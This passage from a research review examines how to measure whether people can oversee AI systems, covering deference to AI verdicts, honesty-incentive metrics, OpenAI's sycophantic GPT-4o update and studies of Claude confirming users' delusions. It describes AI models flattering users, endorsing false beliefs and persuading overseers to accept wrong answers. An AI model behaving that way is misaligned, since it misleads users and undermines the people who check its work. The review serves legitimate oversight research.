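| Self-reported understanding | How well people say they understand, or how sure they are | A long or fluent explanation |
| Agreement with the AI | How often people accept its answer | Trust |
| Accuracy with the explanation in view | How often people are right while they can read it | An explanation that gives away the answer |
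| Simulatability | How well people predict the AI's output on new inputs | Adopting the AI's mistakes along with its knowledge |
| Transfer test | How well people judge new cases without the tutor | Cases that closely resemble the lessons |
| Accuracy split by whether the AI was right | Accuracy on the AI's correct cases and on its errors, separately | Trust raises the first figure, and blanket distrust raises the second |

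### How sure people feel

Tutoring trials and persuasion experiments have shown that people judge their own learning poorly. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 participants read a language model's answers to exam and trivia questions, each with an explanation from the model, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. The researchers compared these estimates with the probability the model assigned to each answer, which participants couldn't see.

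The researchers looked for two gaps between people and the model, one in calibration and one in discrimination. If someone is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers she rates as 80% likely to be correct are correct. Discrimination is the ability to give right answers higher ratings than wrong ones. One of the models answered 55% of its questions correctly. A participant who rated every answer at 55% would be perfectly calibrated, but her ratings wouldn't separate the right answers from the wrong ones.

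People who read the models' ordinary explanations overestimated how often the answers were right. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. Both gaps narrowed when the researchers had the models express doubt in proportion to their own probabilities. But most participants didn't know the subjects of the exam questions, so they could have improved just by noticing how doubtful the model sounded. An overseer could rely on that cue only while the model reported its doubts honestly.

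### Agreement and joint accuracy

Many early studies of explanations measured how often people were right when they saw an AI system's recommendation and explanation. People usually did better than they did alone. But Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that in every study they reviewed that reported such an improvement, the AI alone would have done better still. In one study, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with help, while the AI was right 87.0% of the time. Someone who followed the AI on a random two thirds of the reviews and used their own judgement on the rest would score about 75% without getting any better at recognising fakes.

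Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate, so that blindly following the AI would gain little. Their 1,626 participants judged whether beer and book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. On every task, people with the AI's help did better than people or the AI alone. But explanations produced no significant improvement over showing how confident the AI was. They made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was right, so the losses on wrong recommendations roughly cancelled the gains on correct ones.

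In a pilot study, this effect was weaker when the explanation highlighted words supporting each possible verdict, instead of only those supporting the AI's choice. The researchers then tried showing both sides only when the AI was unsure, but this did not significantly improve accuracy. All of these explanations were about the case being judged, and nobody tested whether reading them made people better at later cases.

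### What judges believe before they check

A person working with an AI can outperform the AI alone even while deferring to it on many questions, so deference can look like skilled oversight. In a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people who could question a language model answered hard questions better than either the people or the model alone. *Confirmation bias* reanalyses the transcripts. On questions of factual knowledge, conversations that led to a right answer averaged 4.5 turns, compared with 5.6 for those that led to a wrong one, and people did best when they asked the model nothing. The reanalysis suggests that people answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest.

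A person can score well by deferring to a model without understanding its answers. Suppose she knows 40% of the answers and guesses the rest from four options, so she scores 55% alone. The model is right 70% of the time on every kind of question. If she answers what she knows and defers on the rest, she scores 82% without assessing any arguments. As models improve, she contributes less, until she approves every answer the model gives.

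The transcripts don't prove that people did this, since easier questions may need less discussion. The researchers found no such pattern on questions about long stories, which people had no time to read in full. The strategy would have been little use there, because people seldom knew an answer on their own.

The main experiment in *Confirmation bias* measured how people's beliefs changed as they checked an AI system's work. Its 106 freelancers each answered 48 two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation involving Lojban, an invented language. They gave a probability for each answer three times: before seeing GPT-4's answer, after seeing it, and after about 20 minutes of online research. They knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right (its actual accuracy was 75%). Half of the freelancers, chosen at random, also received six questions that GPT-4 had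 written to help them check its answer.

This guidance didn't help. People with it finished at 73% accuracy and people without it at 74%, so neither group did better than someone who had accepted every answer. After doing their research, participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer even when that answer was wrong, though their confidence rose less then. One wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

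Some increase in confidence can be reasonable. Suppose a judge starts out 75% confident in each answer, and 20 minutes of research would uncover a contradiction in 40% of wrong answers and in no right ones. If she finds no contradiction, her confidence should rise to 83%, even if the answer is wrong and she missed the flaw. If she finds one, her confidence should fall to zero. Her average confidence in wrong answers should therefore fall from 75% to 50%. In the experiment, that average rose, which suggests that participants treated finding no contradiction as stronger evidence than it was. However, GPT-4 gave only 12 wrong answers, and those may have been unusually hard to check.

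The guidance was also mediocre. Subject experts reviewed the questions GPT-4 had written about its 12 wrong answers and, on average, thought only 39% of them likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer, so better guidance might have worked. The experiment is still a reason to record what judges believe before they see the AI's verdict, because anyone who starts out trusting it may take ordinary supporting details as confirmation.

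### Predicting the AI and judging new cases

Simulatability is how well a person who has read an explanation can predict what the model will do on new inputs. Kim and colleagues proposed testing this for their imagined chess tutor, and the grandmasters who learned from AlphaZero in effect took such a test.

The raw score needs a comparison group, since people can often predict an accurate model's answers by working out the right answers themselves. If a person and a model each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly, and their mistakes are independent, they will agree on 82% of the questions (81% both right, 1% both wrong), even if the person knows nothing about how the model works. Experimenters can subtract the score of people who haven't read the explanation. They can also look at the model's errors separately, because predicting those requires some knowledge of the model.

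A labeller can score perfectly and still share the model's errors, since she can predict a model that follows the snow rule whether she recognises that the rule is wrong or believes it. Bansal and colleagues warn that testing explanations by whether people can guess the model's prediction may be misleading about how well people and AI will make decisions together.

A transfer test is scored against the right answers instead of the model's, but a learner who passes may still have picked up the model's mistakes. If the model is right about 90 of 100 test designs, a biologist who always gives the model's answer also scores 90%. She would be useless as its overseer, because she would approve all ten of its errors.

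### Accuracy split by whether the AI was right

Experimenters can detect this by calculating her accuracy separately on the AI's correct cases and on its errors. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, define two conditional accuracies:

q₀ = Pr(H = 1 | A = 0) and q₁ = Pr(H = 1 | A = 1).

Here H = 1 means the human's answer is correct, and A = 1 means the AI's answer is correct. So q₀ is how often people are right when the AI is wrong, and q₁ is how often they are right when the AI is right. A judge who always agrees with the AI has q₁ = 1 and q₀ = 0, and on yes-or-no questions, one who always contradicts it has q₁ = 0 and q₀ = 1. Overall accuracy is the average of q₀ and q₁, weighted by how often the AI is wrong and right, so it can stay the same or rise while q₀ falls.

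#### Google DeepMind's fact-checking raters

Bridgers (2024), in *Scalable Oversight*, a talk about helping human raters at Google DeepMind, warned that assistance could raise raters' accuracy overall but make them less accurate than they would be alone whenever the assistant was wrong. The company's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also warns that raters might always defer to an assistant that "spoon-fed" them the answer with a persuasive explanation.

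*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested several ways to help people decide whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. An AI fact-checker searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. It ran 50 times on each sentence, and the researchers measured its confidence as the share of runs that gave the most common verdict. Across 1,918 sentences it was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual people. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or less, it was right 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for a majority vote of unaided raters.

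The researchers then gave different groups of raters different parts of the fact-checker's output. Only the version with just the search results and selected quotations significantly improved accuracy on the 280 sentences. When the fact-checker's hidden verdict was right, these raters were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% without help. When it was wrong, they scored 64.0% against 61.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. Raters who also saw the reasoning and the verdict were right 86% of the time when the fact-checker was right, but did significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. Showing two full arguments for opposite verdicts prevented that harm but didn't help when the fact-checker was right.

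Quotations may have been safer because raters had to draw their own conclusions. But as Jain and colleagues acknowledge, the quotations may have been sound even where the final verdict was wrong, so these raters weren't necessarily resisting bad help. The study also tested help only on sentences where the fact-checker was fairly unsure, and an overseer needs to catch confident errors too.

The benefit didn't last into a later round with the same pool of raters, who by then had more practice. Their unaided individual accuracy on the full set had risen to 82.7%. The quotations no longer made a detectable difference, and the full output with the verdict and confidence now lowered accuracy on the 280 sentences. The researchers attribute the change to practice, but they did not assign practice at random, and the raters who kept taking part may have been the better ones. Either way, an assistant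 that helps beginners may hinder the same people once they have learned the task.

#### Eight datasets on overseeing AI

Shi and colleagues applied the split to a much wider range of oversight tasks. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items in eight datasets. People decided, for example, whether an AI assistant's message was deceptive, whether a household robot should carry out a plan, and whether statements about different cultures were true. For each item, they took the most common answer among three raters as the committee's answer.

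They tested two kinds of help:

- With Top-N assistance, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 offered up to three candidate answers, each with a short rationale. The candidates appeared in random order without the model's confidence, to discourage raters from simply taking its favourite.
- With iterative subtask delegation, Google's Gemini 3 Flash split each item into smaller questions. It suggested answers where it was confident and left the others to the rater, then combined the answers for the rater to review.

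Without help, committees were right on 62.5% of the items. Top-N assistance lowered this to 61.7%, and delegation raised it to 64.5%. These overall changes were small because larger changes in opposite directions partly cancelled out. On items that Sonnet got wrong, committee accuracy fell from 36.7% without help to 20.6% with Top-N, and on items that Gemini got wrong, it fell from 36.2% to 21.8% with delegation. On items that the models got right, committee accuracy rose by 7.3 points with Top-N and 11.5 points with delegation.

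The table converts the Top-N results into numbers of correct committee answers per 1,000 items.

| Items | Committee right without help | Committee right with Top-N |
|---|---|---|
| 347 that Sonnet gets wrong | 127 | 71 |
| 653 that Sonnet gets right | 498 | 546 |
| All 1,000 | 625 | 617 |

With help, an overseer whose job is to catch Sonnet's mistakes would find 56 fewer of them, although the bottom row shows little difference. By the same calculation, delegation reduced corrections of Gemini's mistakes from 132 to 80, even though overall accuracy improved. The effect also appeared on a task with obvious safety risks. Committees correctly judged 89.7% of the detailed unsafe plans for a household robot without help, 81.2% with Top-N and 84.9% with delegation.

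Shi and colleagues call these comparisons observational. They collected data for the conditions in separate studies between July and August 2026 and have no record that participants were randomly assigned to conditions, so the groups may have differed in ability or effort. Each kind of help also used a different model, so differences in the results could come from the method or the model. The researchers classified items by the answer each model gave on its own, which wasn't always what the raters saw. On two datasets, that answer came from a version that could search the web, while the assistants could not.

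Mislabelled items could also exaggerate the drop. The researchers required at least 90% of the reference answers in a dataset to be correct. If exactly 90% are, and an AI is truly right on 70% of yes-or-no items, it will appear wrong on 34% of them, but about a fifth of those apparent errors will be mistakes in the labels. Raters whom the AI persuaded on these mislabelled items would have moved towards the truth, yet the analysis would count them as misled. This could explain some of the fall from 36.7% to 20.6%. It could explain the whole fall only if unaided committees had agreed with most of the bad labels and help had changed nearly all of those answers, which seems unlikely.

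#### How the help changed people's answers

Raters who chose from the list did not consider the alternatives much. When Sonnet's favourite candidate was wrong but another was right, they picked the right one only 11% of the time in the deception dataset and 16% of the time in a dataset about which of two replies a user preferred. They couldn't see which candidate was the favourite, so its rationale may have been enough to steer them.

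In one of the deception items, a trading program bought shares after insider tips and told its manager that it had considered the tips. The reference answer is that this report was not deceptive, and all three unaided raters agreed. All three raters with Top-N called it deceptive, but they were less confident than the unaided raters. They seem to have deferred despite having doubts, so their low confidence could at least have prompted someone to check their answer.

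Delegation tended to make raters more confident. This matters when developers combine human and AI judgements by taking whichever is more confident, because a rater who has confidently adopted the model's mistake is less useful for correcting it. In a test of such a rule, the combined answers were 0.5 points less accurate with delegation than with unaided raters, though the difference could be due to chance.

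Splitting a question into subtasks can also steer a rater without any single step looking like an argument. In one item, a user worried that writing for streaming audiences had changed the art, and raters chose between two replies. Unaided raters chose the reply that the original user had preferred. In its subtasks, Gemini asked which reply gave a "more empathetic and detailed validation" and filled in the other reply as the answer. It also noted that the replies shared the same text, but didn't use this. All three raters who saw these subtasks chose the reply Gemini had filled in, and some spent much longer on the item than the unaided raters had, so time spent is a poor sign of independent thought.

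### Whether a protocol rewards honesty

All of these measures describe the judge. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, propose a measure of the AI's incentives instead. They object to rating an oversight method by the judge's accuracy, because a judge who believes whatever the AI chooses to argue is very accurate as long as the AI is usually truthful. That judge provides no oversight, and the AI would lose nothing by lying.

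Their measure, the agent score difference, compares what the AI earns by arguing for the true answer with what it earns by arguing for the false one:

ASD = log p_true − log p_false.

Here p_true is the probability the judge gives to the true answer after the AI has argued for it, and p_false is the probability she gives to the false answer after the AI has argued for it. They come from separate trials, so they needn't add up to 1. If the judge believes the truthful AI with probability 0.8 and the lying one with probability 0.6, the difference between the natural logs is about 0.29. Zero means lying works as well as honesty, and a negative value means it works better.

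The logarithm can make a small advantage look large. If a judge gives the truthful AI a probability of 0.02 and the liar 0.01, the log probabilities differ by 0.69, although she believes neither. In their experiments, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues use a version based on squared errors, which equals twice the gap between the two probabilities. It gives 0.02 for this judge and 0.4 for one whose probabilities differ by 0.2.

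The researchers tried the measure on 100 school mathematics questions, with language models as judge and debaters. Some debaters had a calculator, but the judge did not. Debate rewarded honesty more than any other method they tested. Consultancy did worse than rewarding the AI for matching what the judge believed before hearing from it, and the researchers suspect that the back-and-forth made the judge easier to manipulate. They describe the experiment as a small demonstration. It also relies on models that lie when told to, and a model that had learned in training to mislead people might do so more skilfully.

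A tutor could score well on this measure without teaching anything, for instance if judges noticed that its lies sounded evasive. An experiment on tutoring therefore needs both this measure, to show whether a tutor does better by being honest, and a transfer test, to show whether the judge has learned.

### A worked design

Suppose experimenters recruit 600 biology graduates and randomly assign 200 to each of three groups. Each participant studies one protein design for two hours. In the first group, an honest tutor teaches them why the correct verdict on the design's toxicity is correct. In the second, a tutor tries to convince them of the opposite verdict. The third group studies with a textbook and no tutor. The designs vary between participants and half are toxic, so a general tendency to believe "safe" or "toxic" doesn't favour either tutor.

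The experimenters then switch the tutors off. Participants estimate the probability that the verdict they were taught is correct. They then judge 40 new designs alone, giving their confidence each time. Laboratories have already measured whether these designs are toxic, and the tutor had no part in choosing them. Participants don't see the verdicts of the AI behind the tutors, which judged 20 of the designs correctly and 20 incorrectly. Someone who had learned to imitate the AI perfectly would therefore score 50%.

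The table shows two hypothetical sets of results. In the first, the honest tutor improves understanding. In the second, both tutors only increase confidence.

| Result | No tutor | Understanding: honest tutor | Understanding: false-answer tutor | Confidence only: honest tutor | Confidence only: false-answer tutor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in the verdict taught | – | 85% | 50% | 85% | 80% |
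| Confidence on new designs | 60% | 70% | 62% | 80% | 80% |
| Accuracy where the AI was right | 60% | 76% | 58% | 72% | 71% |
| Accuracy where the AI was wrong | 45% | 65% | 44% | 33% | 34% |
| Accuracy on all 40 designs | 52.5% | 70.5% | 51% | 52.5% | 52.5% |

The honest tutor's learners believe what they were taught equally strongly in both cases, so the strength of their belief alone doesn't distinguish the two. In the first case, they do better on new designs, including those the AI got wrong, and their confidence of 70% is close to their accuracy. The false-answer tutor persuades people much less, which gives an agent score difference of 0.53.

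In the second case, both tutors' learners become more accurate where the AI was right and less accurate where it was wrong. They have picked up the AI's way of judging, including its errors, and are far too confident. The tutors' agent scores differ by only 0.06, so a tutor would gain almost nothing by being honest.

The choice of test cases can strongly affect the overall score. If the AI had been right about 36 of the 40 designs, the honest tutor's learners in the second case would have scored about 68% overall, compared with 58.5% for people without a tutor. Experimenters who looked only at that total would have reported a gain of nearly ten points. They need to include enough cases the AI gets wrong to measure accuracy on those cases separately, and adding participants can't make up for having only a handful of them.

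Small differences in how experimenters collect answers from each group can also produce false results. Shi and colleagues found that their unaided committees at first looked better on one dataset because they had about seven members instead of three. On another dataset, their software had silently discarded a quarter of the unaided answers because people had typed them in an unexpected format, which made delegation look better than it was.

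Experimenters could add a fourth group whose tutor argues for the false verdict using only true statements. This tutor would be closer to what theory predicts of one trained on approval, which may not need to lie. Experimenters could also ask some participants to predict the AI's verdicts on the new designs. If those participants predicted its wrong verdicts and would have rejected them, they would have learned something about the AI as well as about proteins.

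In a third possible result, the honest tutor's learners improve on new designs, but the false-answer tutor convinces people of its verdict just as strongly. Tutoring would then work, but a judge who felt convinced could not tell which kind of tutor she had.

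## Observations of deployed assistants and tutors

An experimenter can choose protein designs whose toxicity is known and randomly assign people to tutors. Companies that run AI assistants seldom have known answers to check against, but they can observe millions of people using a system for their own purposes. They also sometimes train the system on those users' approval.

### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

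On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The updated model flattered people and also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what the company thinks went wrong.

OpenAI trains its models by reinforcement learning with several reward signals for, among other things, whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It says the ratings probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes prefer agreeable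 answers.

This fits the theory that training on approval rewards a model for pleasing the judge as well as for doing better work. However, OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and gave no comparison with a model trained without the new signal, so we can't tell how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

#### Why the tests missed it

The update generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests of mathematics, coding and chat, but none of the company's pre-launch tests specifically tracked sycophancy. Its safety tests mostly covered harm that a malicious user could do with the model. In an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small number of users and compares their reactions with other users', people seemed to like the update.

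Staff also tested the model by talking to it. Some said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI launched the model because users had reacted well, and later said this was the wrong call.

The A/B test measured much the same thing as the new reward signal, so a good result could not settle the testers' doubts.

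The users' ratings were part of the reward and their reactions determined the launch decision, so they did some of an overseer's work. But they were not prepared for it, and nobody had asked them to check the answers or paid them for being right.

The staff testers were closer to real overseers. OpenAI describes them as experienced model designers who know its Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave, but doesn't mention the model teaching them anything before they judged it. Google DeepMind's fact-checking raters got help with individual sentences but no course beforehand. Neither case tests tutoring in actual oversight, though a laboratory could be using it without publishing an account.

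#### What OpenAI changed

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. The company changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then announced changes to how it approves new models. It said it was adding tests for sycophancy and would give more weight to hands-on testing. Problems with deception, reliability or personality could block a launch even when A/B tests looked good. In some cases, volunteers would try a model before its release.

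In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help when people come to regret following a model's advice, but much less when they never find out that the model misled them, because they have no reason to become dissatisfied.

### Distorted beliefs in conversations with Claude

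Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, found signs of such undiscovered errors in conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant. They analysed about 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 for three kinds of harm: users forming false beliefs, making value judgements that aren't really their own, or acting against their own values. They mostly measured the potential for harm, because a transcript seldom shows what someone values or does next.

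To protect users' privacy, language models read the conversations. Claude Haiku 4.5 first removed those unlikely to matter, such as purely technical ones, which left 110,233. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each remaining conversation's potential for each kind of harm, from "none" to "severe". For harm to users' beliefs, failing to correct a minor factual error counted as mild, and confirming a delusion or inventing information counted as severe. If the potential was moderate or severe, Opus also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message Claude had drafted.

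The table combines these results with users' ratings from a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025. "Average" means the share of thumbs-up ratings across that whole sample.

| What Claude might distort | Severe potential | Signs that it happened | Ratings where potential was moderate or severe | Ratings where there were signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
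| Beliefs | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgements | 1 in 2,100 | None found | Above average | Below average |
| Actions | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 | Above average | Below average |

In conversations where Claude might have distorted users' beliefs, it mostly agreed with ideas the users brought up and seldom made things up. In some, it treated coincidences and technical glitches as proof of a conspiracy against the user, who then built a more elaborate theory on each confirmation. The most common subject was what another person was thinking, which neither Claude nor the user could check.

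In its summary of the study, Anthropic stresses that users asked for these answers and usually accepted them with little resistance. This differs from a tutor that plants a new belief by selecting true facts. But a tutor rewarded for approval could also gain by confirming a misconception the biologist already has, if it favours the tutor's designs.

About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of harm, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. Technical oversight is more like software development, so the rates across all subjects are a poor guide to how often a tutor would mislead an overseer.

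#### What the ratings measure

People who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still gave more thumbs-ups than average. Ratings were below average where Claude seemed to have distorted value judgements or actions, but this is partly because the classifiers looked for expressions of regret. People who express regret, for example by telling Claude "you made me do stupid things", are unlikely to give it a thumbs-up.

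Sharma and colleagues compared ratings across different conversations and did not follow users afterwards, so someone who regretted Claude's advice a month later would still count as satisfied. They also couldn't tell how the same users would have rated a reply that challenged them. The low ratings for distorted value judgements are especially uncertain, because the researchers found no confirmed example to test the classifier for such judgements on.

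Instead of using such ratings directly as a reward, developers can use a reward model. Sharma and colleagues also tested one of these, a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 artificial conversations designed to draw out disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and used the preference model to choose among them. The share of disempowering choices changed little when there were more replies to choose from.

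A broader reward may therefore partly offset users' preference for agreement, which is consistent with OpenAI's belief about its main reward signal. But in this test it did not correct the model's existing habits. The grader that identified disempowering replies was also inconsistent, so the test could have missed a small effect.

#### How reliable the classifiers are

To validate the classifiers, one person rated 50 conversations on the three kinds of harm and on four factors that might make harm more likely, such as a user's vulnerability. Opus gave the same rating 74% of the time and a rating within one level 96% of the time.

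This is enough to identify broad patterns, but not to measure rare events precisely. Opus rated about 1,140 conversations as having severe potential to distort beliefs. If it gave that rating wrongly to one in 150 of the conversations that reached it, about 735 of those ratings would be mistakes. A check of 50 conversations would probably not reveal an error that rare.

Some errors went in the other direction. In a separate check, the first filter removed about 12% of the conversations in which Opus would have found moderate or severe potential for harm. Users also often leave without saying what they did next, so Sharma and colleagues think their figures for actual harm are probably too low. They advise against treating any of the rates as precise.

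A larger problem for research on knowledge gaps is that the classifier, Opus, had no correct answers to check the conversations against. It can recognise a delusion about a secret plot, but it would miss a plausible mistake that it shares with the Claude model in the conversation. If the mistake were about how a protein folds, the user would miss it too.

Moderate or severe potential for harm became more common in the rated conversations during 2025, with a sharp rise around June. The researchers couldn't determine why. Claude may have changed, users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems, or different people may have begun leaving ratings. As models make fewer basic errors, people may also submit fewer ratings about those errors, which would make other problems look more common.

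### Whether companies test for learning

Published evaluations of deployed tutors have measured satisfaction, learning, and the work students do with help, but there are too few evaluations to show which measure is most common.

OpenAI's study mode instructs ChatGPT to guide students through a problem and check their understanding. OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) describes a randomized trial with more than 300 college students preparing for exams in neuroscience and microeconomics. One group studied with Google Search and YouTube, without AI-generated summaries. The others could use one of two versions of study mode in sessions of about 40 minutes.

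In microeconomics, students with access to study mode scored about 15% higher than the other group. In neuroscience, their scores were not distinguishable from the other group's, and technical problems had reduced the time some of them spent studying. OpenAI counted everyone who was offered study mode, however much they used it, so the result estimates the effect of offering it. The company described these as early results and said its analysis was still under way.

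OpenAI argues that exams taken soon after studying miss changes in persistence, motivation and creative problem solving, so it is developing a Learning Outcomes Measurement Suite. The suite uses AI classifiers to find moments of learning in conversations. Other models grade whether the learner achieved their aim and how well the tutor taught, and track the same learner over time. The suite also includes standard tests of abilities such as critical thinking and memory, and can use exam scores where schools supply them. Researchers at the University of Tartu and Stanford are working with OpenAI to study the suite with nearly 20,000 Estonian students aged 16 to 18.

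Durham University's *OpenAI says AI is good for learning* is sceptical of a company inventing a new measure to show that its own product works. This concern applies most to the automated grades, because outside organisations develop the standard tests. OpenAI also wants to use the suite's results to improve its models. If the automated grades were used as a training reward, a tutor could learn to hold conversations that look like good teaching. Developers would then need independent exams to check whether students had learned more.

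The trial of Medly in English schools used tests of this kind. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* reports that the trial platform assigned pupils to groups independently of their teachers and the researchers, and blocked the comparison group from the relevant Medly lessons. The pupils had already covered the material in class, so the trial measured Medly's effect on revision, not on learning new material.

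Other evaluations rely on weaker evidence of learning. *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (2026) describes a five-week trial that varied what students did after each practice session. When they received AI feedback and reflected on particular things they had said, they rated the exercise 1.29 points more useful for learning, on a seven-point scale, than when they reflected on the whole session without feedback. They also wrote longer reflections. But they rated only 91 of 171 sessions, and neither result shows whether they became better therapists.

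OpenAI's *Better answers, broader thinking* (2026) describes an experiment by Bocconi University researchers with more than 1,000 students, in which access to ChatGPT improved the quality and coherence of their work on an assignment. Like the practice scores in Bastani and colleagues' school trial, this result reflects the tool's ability as well as the students'.

### Outside access to the evidence

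Most of this evidence comes from companies reporting on their own products, though OpenAI disclosed an embarrassing failure and Anthropic published unfavourable findings about Claude. Readers of *Who's in Charge?* can't check its ratings against the conversations, because the paper contains no raw user data.

In spring 2026, Anthropic (2026) let three outside groups design their own studies of its usage data. The groups came from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. Each group studied about 250,000 conversations, and Anthropic agreed not to control their conclusions. To protect privacy, Anthropic gave the researchers only categories and counts from its analysis tool.

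The Stanford group found that more than half of the conversations involved consequential work, which affects other people or is hard to undo. In nearly three quarters, the person set the direction and Claude assisted. Yet people varied in how much they understood and learned from what Claude produced, so an overseer who directs an AI system's work may not understand it.

The tool can also make conversations look worse than they are. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that if researchers ask Claude to name a problem in every conversation, it will find one, however small. It may label a correct answer "overconfidence" just because it lacks caveats. The tool's original validation covered conversation topics, not judgements about a model's behaviour or a user's emotions. Anthropic withheld one set of the Oxford group's results because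 it strongly suspected that a badly worded question had produced misleading categories.

Anthropic recommends classifiers with fixed categories for measuring how common something is. Sharma and colleagues used these for their main rates and allowed a rating of "none". But their findings about how distortion happens, including that Claude seldom invented information, come from AI-written summaries of groups of conversations. These summaries are open to the same kind of error.
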